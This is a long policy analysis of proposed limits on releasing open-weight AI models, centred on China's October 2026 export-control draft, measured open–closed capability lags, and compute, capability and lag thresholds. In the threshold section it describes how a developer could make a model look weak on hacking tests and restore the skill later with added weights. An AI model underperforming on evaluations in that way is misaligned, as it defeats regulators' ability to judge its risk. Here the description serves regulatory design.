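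A release limit would therefore harm ByteDance very little and Alibaba only somewhat more. Moonshot and Z.AI would lose much more, since they release the weights of their flagship models and have no large cloud business to rely on instead. DeepSeek would lose part of its reputation, but it is the company least likely to resist because the state is a shareholder.

### What Beijing gains

Cheung and Wang argue that open weights help China's chipmakers compete with Nvidia. Once a developer publishes a model, engineers at Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can tune their chips and software to run it well. Their chips are still far less powerful than Nvidia's, and Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

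Having the weights also lets ministries, banks and the army run a model offline on classified data, with no supplier able to cut them off. But private copies would serve the state as well as a public release would, and the same is true in France.

Public releases matter more for Beijing's influence abroad. In July, 29 countries founded the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises developing countries better access to AI. Singapore, a wealthy country, built a model for its national AI programme on Alibaba's Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a professor at a Chinese law school quoted by Cheung and Wang, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. An article in Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised telecom equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to countries such as Ethiopia, which later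 found it hard to do without its supplier.

The influence China gains from open-weight models probably doesn't depend on releasing its best ones. A health ministry that wants a chatbot in a local language could manage with a model one generation behind the best. Beijing could therefore hold back its strongest weights and keep much of the goodwill.

State support has played a substantial role in the success of Chinese open models, but it is not guaranteed to continue. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) warned of this seven months before the first reports of possible restrictions.

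### The talks with developers

In early July 2026 Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Chinese officials had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI attended. Two of the sources said the discussion covered both closed and more open models. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear when or whether they would take effect.

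One source said officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. These ideas suggest that Beijing was at least as worried about losing valuable technology as about what criminals might do with it. In April it had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. But two of the sources said officials were also deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese interests.

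The three-tier system that soon became associated with the talks came from a separate roundtable on open-source AI that the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held in May. Chen Bing, a professor at Nankai University, proposed there that developers of basic open technology should only have to file a notice with the regulator. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Technology that bears on national security would in principle stay private or be shared only within a strictly controlled group. Reuters cited the roundtable as a hint of what restrictions might look like, but had not learned how the ministry's own plans would work. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) later described barring public release as one of the options in the ministry's talks, which goes further than Reuters's reporting.

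Some Chinese scholars want a stricter rule than Chen's. Huang Li proposes a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Read literally, the category for computer weaknesses would cover almost every good programming model.

### Xi's speech

Xi Jinping opened the Shanghai conference on 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. He urged the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but, as CNAS points out, he also called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". That second call counts against the conclusion some observers drew from the speech, that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risks.

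Webster thinks the speech reflected a tension that the government hasn't resolved. Chinese leaders have long insisted on both development and security, and Xi's second point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Xi's phrase "open source and openness" dates from a 2017 national AI plan, when it referred to sharing technology in general, so it need not mean that developers should publish the weights of every model.

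Kristy Loke, a researcher who contributed to the report by Graylin and colleagues, takes the speech as a firmer commitment. Loke sees openness as a long-term strategy that grew out of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies from 2018 onwards. But Loke also thinks that whether future Chinese AI takes the form of open-weight releases is "almost beside the point", because companies can also share know-how and infrastructure. So even on Loke's reading, the speech doesn't guarantee that Moonshot may publish whatever it likes.

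A few days later the *Financial Times* reported that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced models and chip designs, though Reuters could not verify the report. Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs* described signs of a more selective strategy, in which China would promote its AI services and less sensitive models abroad but guard the weights it considered strategically important. By late July, a commentary account run by state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the idea of tiers to ordinary readers.

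But the leaders of Chinese AI companies said in Shanghai that they faced no government pressure to close their models. Graylin suggests three explanations: the leaders hadn't yet heard about the plans, officials disagreed among themselves, or the restriction would be narrower than a general move to closed weights. The draft that appeared in October fits the third explanation best.

### The draft of 16 October

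China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies may not export prohibited technologies under any circumstances and need a licence to export restricted ones.

Beijing has used the catalogue for AI before. In August 2020, President Trump ordered a ban on dealings with ByteDance. Three weeks later, the Commerce Ministry added technology for personalised recommendations to the catalogue's restricted list, as Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* recounts. ByteDance's TikTok relies on such technology, so Beijing gained a say in any sale of the app.

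On 16 October 2026, the ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports (Xinhua, *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见*, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The proposal would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the export of the other 26.

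Two of the AI entries deal directly with hacking. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). The ministry said that the malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure or defence systems, and could threaten China and the rest of the world if non-state groups obtained it.

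Whether the draft covers a large model seems to depend more on the data used to train it than on what it can do. According to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the prohibited exports include both models trained on China's "core data" and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. "Core data" is the most sensitive category in China's data security law, followed by "important data". An analyst quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the draft prohibits "core" large models and restricts "important" ones, which probably refers to the same two categories.

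These entries would protect Chinese secrets, but they wouldn't necessarily keep a dangerous model private. A model could learn to attack hospitals from public code without using any core data.

The ministry published answers to reporters' questions on the same day, reprinted in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). They explain how the rules would apply to different ways of taking AI abroad:

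| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Exports a prohibited technology | Not allowed |
| Installs a restricted model on other people's machines abroad | Needs a licence |
| Installs a restricted model in its own foreign cloud | May get an automatic licence |
| Releases AI technology as open source | Automatic licence or similar easing |
| Lets foreigners use a restricted model through an API, website or app | Outside the controls on models |
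| Puts a lightweight version of a restricted model on users' own devices | Outside the controls on models |
| Exports technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry says a company with an automatic licence could export almost as soon as it had reported what it was exporting. An ordinary licence takes much longer. Under China's general rules, officials have 30 working days to review a restricted technology and up to 15 more to check the signed contract. The ordinary procedure would be a poor fit for a public release, which has no contract and no single buyer.

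An automatic licence would still change the legal position of an open release. The Chinese draft treats an open-source release as an export that needs a licence, and exempts a technology only once it is already public. Under American export rules, it is unclear whether uploading weights publicly is an export. The Chinese licence requirement would tell officials about a release before it happened. If they later wanted to review the strongest models, they could limit the automatic licence without creating a new system.

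The ministry's answers leave open whether the prohibition on technology for generating malicious code applies to general models such as GLM-5.3, which can build working exploits. A strict official could decide that it does and forbid the model's release. The prohibition more likely covers tools made for writing malware, because the strict reading would also ban most frontier models that are good at programming, and the ministry promised that the vast majority of AI technology would remain free to export. If so, a general model with the same abilities would probably count at most as restricted technology, and could be released under an automatic licence.

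### Since the announcement

Part of the plan took effect immediately, on 16 October. Companies must now register before they export any of the listed technologies, and the requirement also covers exports already under way. Xinhua's text lists three cases: transferring ownership to someone abroad, licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, and changing the technology's owner or controller to a foreign one. The ministry can add others by notice.

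Open-source release is not on that list. A developer that publishes weights under an MIT licence does license them for use abroad, since the licence covers foreign users too. But companies must enter the recipient, the country and the expected value of the deal on the registration form, which makes little sense for a file that anyone can download for free. Each company has to decide whether it needs to register. A cautious one would probably ask the ministry before publishing a flagship model, and a private warning might be enough to stop the release.

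The public could comment until 15 November. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so the registration rule remains in force and the licensing rules are still proposals. This delay is normal, since a draft revision from December 2022 took almost a year to be finalized and one on battery technology from January 2025 took about six months. At that pace, the new rules would be finalized between spring and autumn 2027, and they could change before then.

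Foreign observers disagree about how much the draft matters. Two weeks before it came out, Fedasiuk predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026) that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. CNAS says the draft signalled a potential shift away from Beijing's long embrace of open weights. In her Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing isn't shutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can. The ministry's answers support Thorbecke, because an official who wanted to end open releases would be unlikely to have offered them an automatic licence.

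### Which risks could change Beijing's mind?

Webster doubts the most common prediction, that Beijing will restrict developers once their open models help dissidents organise against the Communist Party. Going online in China involves several identity checks, and the authorities watch the platforms that reach large audiences. Developers also train their models to follow some political restrictions. Fine-tuning can remove these restrictions, but a dissident would still have to reach people over monitored networks.

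He considers cyberattacks a more likely trigger. Criminals or hostile governments could use a Chinese open model against Chinese systems, or an attack elsewhere could damage the country's reputation and lead to recriminations like those over the Covid pandemic. However, China was already vulnerable to foreign hackers, and a better model only adds to that vulnerability. An attacker also needs skill, computing power and a motive. Officials might therefore look for evidence that some group had been waiting for a better open model, and might not react to a benchmark score alone.

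The second argument has weakened since Webster made it in August. In the autumn, attackers needed less skill because they combined cheap models with ready-made hacking software that needed little supervision.

An engineer at Z.AI told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights hardly affects China's security, because few people have the computing power to use the largest models at a threatening scale. The United States does, the engineer said, but it already has stronger models. That reasoning is sound enough for the United States, but it is weak for criminals because they can rent a server for a few days.

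Webster also lists biological and chemical weapons as a possible trigger. A laboratory demonstration that a model could help someone make a new pathogen might alarm the leadership enough to act. But Beijing could require safer models instead of closed ones, for example by having developers filter training data or train models to refuse harmful requests. Which method it chose would matter a great deal to other countries, because filtering is much harder to undo than refusal training once the weights are public.

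Webster also explains why Beijing might wait. Chinese open models were roughly six months behind the best American ones, so officials may expect any new danger to appear in the United States first. They would then have time to block the next Chinese release or copy safeguards that had worked. Waiting depends on Americans noticing the danger and disclosing it. OpenAI was slow to notice July's break-in at Hugging Face, and if a laboratory kept a similar problem secret, Beijing would get no warning.

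Other analysts expect Beijing to act eventually. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego thinks China may come to see models with abilities like those of Mythos as too dangerous to release openly (quoted in Shen 2026, *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*). A Lawfare article predicts that hackers will use capable Chinese models in ways that embarrass the Party, and that the Party will not tolerate the political risk.

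GLM-5.3 is the best test of these predictions so far. Its hacking ability was close to that of Mythos Preview, and Z.AI still published the weights. If Beijing has a limit in mind, apparently either GLM-5.3 didn't cross it or officials had no good way to measure whether it did.

### Will the benefits of openness prevail?

The case against a blanket ban on open releases is partly commercial. If Chinese developers depend on foreign demand for growth, a ban would hurt them when they are most vulnerable. It would also disappoint the countries that have just joined Beijing's new organisation. Loke expects regulators to prohibit clear misuse while continuing to explore testing, disclosure and different rules for different levels of risk, as they have done with other kinds of AI since 2023.

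That is probably right about a blanket ban, but it applies less to a ban on only the strongest models. The draft exempts online services, so Moonshot could keep the weights of its next flagship private and still sell access to it in Brazil or Indonesia. It would lose American and European customers who refuse to send data to a Chinese company, unless it could persuade a local cloud company to run a private copy under licence.

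It is harder to judge whether Chinese officials worry enough about misuse to use their powers. Graylin found that regulators were still mainly concerned with political content, and that developers treated safety as a matter of following the rules. At the same conference, Triolo saw a maturing network of Chinese laboratories and institutes that study the dangers of frontier models. Both could be right, since the scientists who study a risk are often not the people who regulate it. Graylin thought proposals about criminals and terrorists would have a better chance in Beijing than proposals about AI escaping human control, so an attack would fit what officials already worry about.

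### After an attack in China

An attack in China using a Chinese open model would probably lead to restrictions within days. Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, and the ministry had already brought several of them together by July. Officials could call these companies and tell them to withhold their next weights. They wouldn't have to wait for the catalogue, and developers would be unlikely to sue.

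China has reacted this way to a scientific scandal. In November 2018 the researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, which caused outrage around the world. Within days the government ordered him to stop his work, and a court sent him to prison a year later. A general law took more than two years. In 2021 China made implanting gene-edited embryos a crime.

After a deadly AI attack, the automatic licence for open releases would be an obvious thing to change. Beijing could keep it for smaller models and require a security review for the strongest, much as Chen proposed. The Shanghai AI Lab may be the best qualified to do the testing, since it trains large models itself and runs a widely used testing system. But Triolo found little public evidence that it has the authority to demand another company's model before release, or that its results decide whether regulators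 approve one. The lab would also be judging competitors to its own models.

Beijing might also try to keep the new models within China. That would be difficult if thousands of Chinese companies still received the weights, because one employee could upload them to a foreign site. To prevent that, officials would have to limit the weights to a few trusted users, and many of the domestic benefits of openness would disappear.

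China would respond differently if the attackers had used an American closed model. Chinese officials already fear that Washington might use Mythos against them. They could present the attack as proof that China needs its own powerful models for defence, and open releases might even gain support.

### After an attack abroad

If foreign investigators traced an attack to a Chinese model, Beijing would probably start by denying responsibility. The evidence would often be weak enough to dispute. China might also say, as an American developer would, that the company had published a general tool that a criminal misused.

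Beijing reacted badly to foreign demands over Covid. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the pandemic's origins. The next month China put tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley. China said it was responding to unfair pricing, but many Australians saw the tariffs as punishment. If Washington publicly demanded a ban on Chinese open models after an attack, Chinese officials might avoid any visible restriction that looked like an admission of guilt. They could still quietly tell Moonshot or DeepSeek to keep the next model private.

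Beijing's response would also depend on the victims' nationality. It could dismiss accusations from Washington as part of US-China rivalry, but it would have more trouble ignoring them from Indonesia, Brazil or Pakistan, all reported founding members of its new AI organisation. If a Chinese model helped someone shut down hospitals in Jakarta, China's offer of free AI would look much less attractive.

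Smaller attacks have had no clear effect on China's rules so far. There is no public sign that Beijing tightened them in response to the autumn's rise in AI-assisted hacking.

A mass-casualty attack abroad would therefore make China more likely to restrict its strongest models, though not as likely as an attack at home would. Chinese developers would most plausibly keep their best new weights private, sell online access to those models, and continue publishing weaker ones. Outsiders might learn of the change only when a developer released a flagship model and never published its weights. Even then, they would have trouble telling whether the developer was following a government order or had made a business decision, as Alibaba did with Qwen 3.6.

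## Could limits cover only future frontier releases?

A release limit could exempt models that are already published and cover only later, more capable ones. Governments would then not have to attempt the hopeless task of recalling copies of GLM-5.3. But open-weight models would keep improving while legislators debated, and any capabilities released before the law took effect would remain public permanently. If the law took effect nine months after the attack, open models would by then be roughly as capable as the best closed models were five months after the attack.

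### Who proposes what

The bluntest design is a ban on open models above a threshold. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, argued that for some highly capable models of the near future, "open-sourcing may pose sufficiently extreme risks to outweigh the benefits" (quoted by CSET). MacCarthy makes the strongest recent case in Tech Policy Press. He would outlaw open models that fail a safety assessment. He doesn't need the ban to work perfectly, because he expects it to drive those models underground, where ordinary companies and users would find them about as unappealing as stolen credit cards. In The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI gives a reason to accept the drawbacks of a ban, which is that hospitals can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware crew can.

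MacCarthy lists cyberattack tools among the things that people already get from the dark web, which is awkward for his comparison. His ban would keep a dangerous model from amateurs much better than from professional criminals.

In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei instead proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. But he doesn't set a pass mark in the statement or specify what happens to a model that fails. If failure blocks publication, his proposal treats a dangerous open model much as MacCarthy's does; otherwise, the developer can still publish it.

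The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, favours selective openness. Özcan and colleagues there propose releasing models in tiers, depending on each model's demonstrated safety and the risks of its setting. A model that might help criminals could go to a restricted group of users, while a safer one could go to everyone.

Delaying release is the mildest limit, and some developers already do it. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Thinking Machines Lab has published a plan to offer access first through a monitored service and eventually through open weights. According to SmarterX, the company would widen access only when the evidence supports it.

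### The case against any limit

*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) makes the best case against restrictions, at least for hacking. A model that finds flaws for attackers also finds them for defenders, so the outcome depends on who adopts it faster. Saxe thinks defenders have the advantage because they are more numerous, own far more chips, and can check their software before releasing it. He thinks skilled attackers gain less because they can already break into any organisation they choose. He adds that AI has been able to help with scams and impersonation for years without transforming crime.

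Saxe's point about skilled attackers is persuasive, but it leaves out unskilled attackers, who have the most to gain from a model that does the work for them. He also wrote on 1 July, before GLM-5.3 and the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks. He accepts that attackers can make an open model more useful to them than a closed one by removing its safeguards and training it further. He takes this as a reason to make closed models widely available to defenders, but a supporter of release limits could take it as a reason to restrict open models.

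Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, objects that licensing suits large companies that would rather not compete with open models. Exempting small developers only partly answers this objection, because a threshold near the frontier would still cover a start-up once its models were good enough to threaten OpenAI's sales.

Some people who are more worried about AI object for a different reason. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the main danger is AI that builds ever more powerful AI inside the leading companies, and that open models are too weak to do this. The writer, who works for a company that serves open models, wants to stop frontier development instead. That would eventually slow open models too, since many of their developers learn from closed ones. But it wouldn't stop anyone from publishing a model that was already good enough to help with an attack.

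### Three kinds of threshold

A future-only limit needs a line between models that developers may publish freely and models that they may not. Lawmakers could base it on the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do in tests, or how far it lags behind the best closed models.

| Threshold | Main advantage | How a developer could game it | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer can estimate it before training starts | Distil a stronger model, or leave some training to others | Better methods produce the same ability with less compute |
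| Tested capability | It measures the danger itself | Make the model look weak, or add the missing skill later | Models outgrow the tests |
| Distance behind the frontier | It moves without new legislation | Dispute the index, or pick a favourable comparison | The permitted level rises however dangerous it becomes |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American bills often use a high compute threshold. Data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, shows that such a threshold can miss an open model as capable as a closed model it covers. Grok 4, a closed model from July 2025, scored 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scored 148 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴, or roughly one eighty-sixth as much. The Grok figure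 is speculative, but even a tenfold error would leave a wide gap. A threshold of 10²⁶ or the EU's 10²⁵ would have covered Grok 4 and missed Kimi K2.5.

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered Kimi K2.5, but also the smallest version of Llama 3.1, which runs on a laptop. That may be acceptable if developers only have to notify a regulator, but banning the release of such a small model would be absurd.

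A capability threshold avoids this by testing for the dangerous skill directly. But while developers try to score well on public benchmarks, which Epoch AI suspects is why open models do worse on private benchmarks, a developer that needed a licence would want a low score on hacking. It could leave out the last stage of training on hacking, pass the test, and later publish a small file of extra weights that restored the skill. The regulator would therefore have to keep its tests secret, do its own fine-tuning of the model, and treat any later add-on as part of the release.

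Tests also age quickly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes every benchmark as "a product of a particular era". In July 2026, the best closed models could build a complete browser exploit in the government's tests, and no open model could. GLM-5.3 reached that level in August. A statute that used this ability as its threshold might soon cover most good programming models, including many that add nothing to what attackers already have.

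The Commerce Department's 2025 rule is a loose precedent for setting limits by distance behind the frontier. It exempted closed models that had used less compute than the best open one. A law could do the reverse and allow a developer to publish weights once closed models of equal ability had been available for, say, nine months, which would give defenders a predictable head start. But nine months after the release of a closed model that could design a pandemic virus, the law would let anyone publish an open model that could do the same. A company could also delay the start of the nine months for its open competitors by keeping its best model private.

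The most workable law would probably use all three criteria. The regulator would use a low compute threshold to learn which models are coming and tests after hostile fine-tuning to decide which ones are dangerous. A model's distance from the frontier could help set the length of a delay. The regulator should also compare each new model with what was public when the law took effect, so that small increases can't add up unnoticed.

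### Measuring the open–closed lag

The open–closed lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open model matching it. Estimates from the past 14 months range from about two to seven months, partly because researchers measured different abilities and defined "matching" differently.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
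| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

For the October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI plotted the best open and closed models since January 2023 on its index. The researchers measured how much later open models reached each score, then averaged the delays. They counted an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores wasn't statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. The delays averaged three and a half months, though Epoch AI's headline figure was three. The 90% confidence interval ran from about one month to just over five.

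For the May 2026 estimate, the researchers took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To judge significance, they recalculated the index many times with random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level if it won in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average gap was four months. It rose to six when they required the open model's own score to be higher.

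The 5% rule is generous to open models, as a rough check shows. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, and Epoch AI has separately found that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year. That gives

$$\frac{8}{14} \times 12 \approx 6.9 \text{ months}$$

which is closer to the stricter result. The rise from three months to four is also poor evidence that open models are falling further behind, since the methods differ and the first estimate's confidence interval includes both numbers.

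For hacking, Epoch AI uses a version of the index built from cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Counting back from October to those two models gives Barry's lag of six to seven months. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, so a difference of one month means little. AISI found a lag of four to seven months in its own tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

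The lag also grows between open releases. When Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, GPT-5.5 was only about four months old. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports the lag both at release and later, using a different index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind that day.

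All of these estimates leave out models that companies have built but not released. If OpenAI or Anthropic had a model at a given capability level months before releasing it, the real lag is longer than the measured one.

### What a law could still withhold

Suppose an attack on 1 January 2027 leads to a law that takes effect on 1 October. If *T* is the date the law takes effect and *L* is the lag, open models on that date match the closed frontier of

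$$F = T - L$$

With a lag of four months, *F* is about 1 June 2027. Everything closed models could do by then is already available in an open model, so the law can withhold only capabilities that closed models first achieved after that date.

| Law takes effect | Lag | Open models match the closed frontier of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2027 (nine months) | 4 months, general | About 1 June 2027 |
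| 1 October 2027 | 6 to 7 months, hacking | March 2027 |
| 12 February 2027 (six weeks) | 4 months, general | Mid-October 2026 |
| 12 February 2027 | 6 to 7 months, hacking | Mid-July to mid-August 2026 |

Acting in February instead of October would withhold another seven and a half months of progress. Using a different lag estimate changes the result by only two or three months, so a government would gain more by acting sooner than by refining the estimate.

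Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's hacking index in late October 2026, both scoring 171. If open models need up to seven months to match them, they should do so by late May 2027. A law in force on 12 February could keep that level of hacking ability out of open releases, but one in force on 1 October would be at least four months too late.

Passing a law quickly would achieve little if it took effect much later. If Congress passed a law six weeks after the attack, but with the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay, it would apply from August 2028. By then, open models would match the best closed models of April 2028.

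Even a prompt law would at first withhold only a few months of progress, but that amount would grow if the limit lasted. With a four-month lag and no limit, open models on 1 October 2028 would match the closed frontier of June 2028. If the 2027 law permanently barred anything better than what was already public, open models would still be at the June 2027 level, and if it delayed each release by six months, they would be at the December 2027 level. These figures assume that every capable developer obeys, including those in countries that never agreed to the law.

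They also assume steady progress, but real releases come in jumps. In mid-2024, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model matched the best closed model on Epoch AI's index. After a release like that in September 2027, the October law would withhold almost nothing at first.

### A rush before the deadline

Announcing a deadline gives developers a reason to publish before it. When Congress banned the manufacture of many semi-automatic weapons in 1994, it let people keep and sell the ones that already existed, and manufacturers raised production before the ban took effect. A limit that covers only future releases of model weights has the same weakness, and a developer needs to publish only one copy before the deadline.

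The companies with the best closed models are unlikely to join a rush to release open weights, because OpenAI and Anthropic would be giving away what they sell. Developers that already planned an open release are more likely to bring it forward, but their models would be weaker. Mistral's Large 4, for example, would have been much weaker if it had been released three weeks before its training ended. However, somebody else could continue training a model that was released early, and a rushed release would probably get less safety testing.

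The best way to prevent developers from rushing out models before the limits take effect is to pause releases temporarily within days of the attack. Without a pause, the damage would mostly be limited to models that were nearly finished. In the worst case, a developer that is failing financially or opposes the law on principle would publish the weights of its closed flagship model. That would immediately cut the lag between closed and open models to almost nothing, and Congress could not punish the developer afterwards because the release was legal at the time.

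### Old models that improve later

Exempting a published model also leaves people free to improve it. Axios reports that Z.AI turned GLM-5.2's base model into GLM-5.3 partly by training it on hacking tasks in controlled environments. Anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 could have tried the same. By October 2027, people who wanted to get around the law would have much better models to start from.

A new law could treat an altered model as a new release whenever it crossed the capability threshold. A compute threshold would work badly here because a few weeks of well-chosen training may add very little to a model's total training compute, even if fine-tuning counts towards that total, as it does under California's 2025 AI safety law. The new law would also need to bind hosting sites, since an anonymous uploader has no reason to apply for a licence. CSIS points out that California's law and New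 York's RAISE Act impose duties only on developers.

None of this would restrict a gang that improves a model in private. The gang would still need good training tasks, chips and people who know how to use them, and few groups had all three in 2026. That is a decent reply to the objection for the first year or two, but it gets weaker as training methods spread and the exempt models get closer to the threshold on their own.

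Distillation requires a stronger model to copy. A release limit would make distillation harder by keeping the strongest models behind services whose providers can look for customers who collect huge numbers of answers and cut them off. Amodei wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation as well, though he thinks copying can't bring China's best models level with America's.

A law could also cover models distilled from frontier models. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted them as frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million. A developer might spend less than that to avoid the rule, so a capability test would again be safer.

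### Cheaper training and cheaper use

Falling training costs let more developers build a model above the threshold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, matching the performance of a model that cost $100 million to train in October 2027 would cost about $12.5 million two years later and $1.6 million after four, even if chips got no cheaper. A regulator that began by watching perhaps a dozen companies could end up watching hundreds.

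The hardest objection to answer is that small laboratories will eventually be able to train models as capable as the ones the limit covers. The regulator could keep lowering its compute threshold, but it would then have to supervise universities and small companies that had never built anything dangerous. Capability tests would still identify the dangerous models, provided that the regulator knew about them. A future-only limit would therefore delay the problem by some years. That delay may be worth having if governments and companies use it to strengthen their defences, because a 2027 frontier model's attacks might no longer work by the time a small laboratory can train one.

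Falling costs of use are a separate problem because they let more people run existing models. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 a task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Lower prices help attackers try more targets, but they don't give anyone a more capable model. A release limit can't affect the falling cost of running models that are already public.

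Small models can blur this distinction. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. This makes advanced AI cheaper to use, but it comes from training new small models, which a future-only limit could cover if its threshold were based on ability. A threshold based on size or compute would probably not cover them.

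### What delay would buy defenders

Claude Mythos Preview is the best example of a useful delay. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and shared it with selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Z.AI published the weights of a roughly comparable model almost five months later. In that time the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues, who have an interest in showing that Anthropic's caution was worthwhile.

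Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that the delay mattered so much. In early October he had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, because little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called Black October. At the end of the month, Lambert largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it.

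His comparison is also flawed because defenders had spent almost five months looking for vulnerabilities that a model like GLM-5.3 could exploit by the time it appeared. A quiet September therefore doesn't show that April would have been quiet without that work, and it may even suggest that the delay helped.

Finding a flaw is only the start. The software's maintainers have to fix it, and users have to install the fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested what an attacker could do in between. Mozilla publishes the code for some Firefox security fixes before it ships them to users. Using only those fixes, GLM-5.3 worked out the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A victim had only to load a malicious web page for the attacker to read files on the computer. (As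 Lambert notes, the attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.)

A wave of fixes can therefore help attackers for a while if they already have a capable open model. Mozilla could narrow this gap by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them. A hospital whose scanners run old software would find the gap harder to narrow, and a delay that ended before it had updated them would give it little protection.

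Open models now gain new hacking abilities six to seven months after closed models do. A compulsory six-month delay on open releases would roughly double that head start for defenders, to about a year. Most of the benefit depends on who can use the closed models in the meantime. If only a few large companies have access, they can fix widely used browsers and operating systems, but nobody will check the specialised software of a water utility. A law that imposes a delay should therefore also require early access for the people who maintain such software.

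Six months is far too short for biology if defences take years, as Amodei expects. A limit on biological capability would have to last until those defences existed or until a developer could show that its model lacked the dangerous knowledge. Developers would therefore need a licence that a regulator could refuse, with no date on which the weights automatically became public.

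## Would a limit hold across borders?

A licence requirement binds only developers in the countries that impose it, but people in any country can download a model published elsewhere. A release limit therefore works only if every country with a developer near the frontier enforces it. As of December 2026, those countries are China, the United States and France. China matters most because its developers publish the strongest open-weight models. So far, China and the United States have agreed only to hold talks.

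### Who can publish near the frontier

| Country | Developers that publish strong models | Developers that keep their best weights private |
|---|---|---|
| China | Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Xiaomi | ByteDance |
| United States | Meta, Amazon | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| France | Mistral | None |

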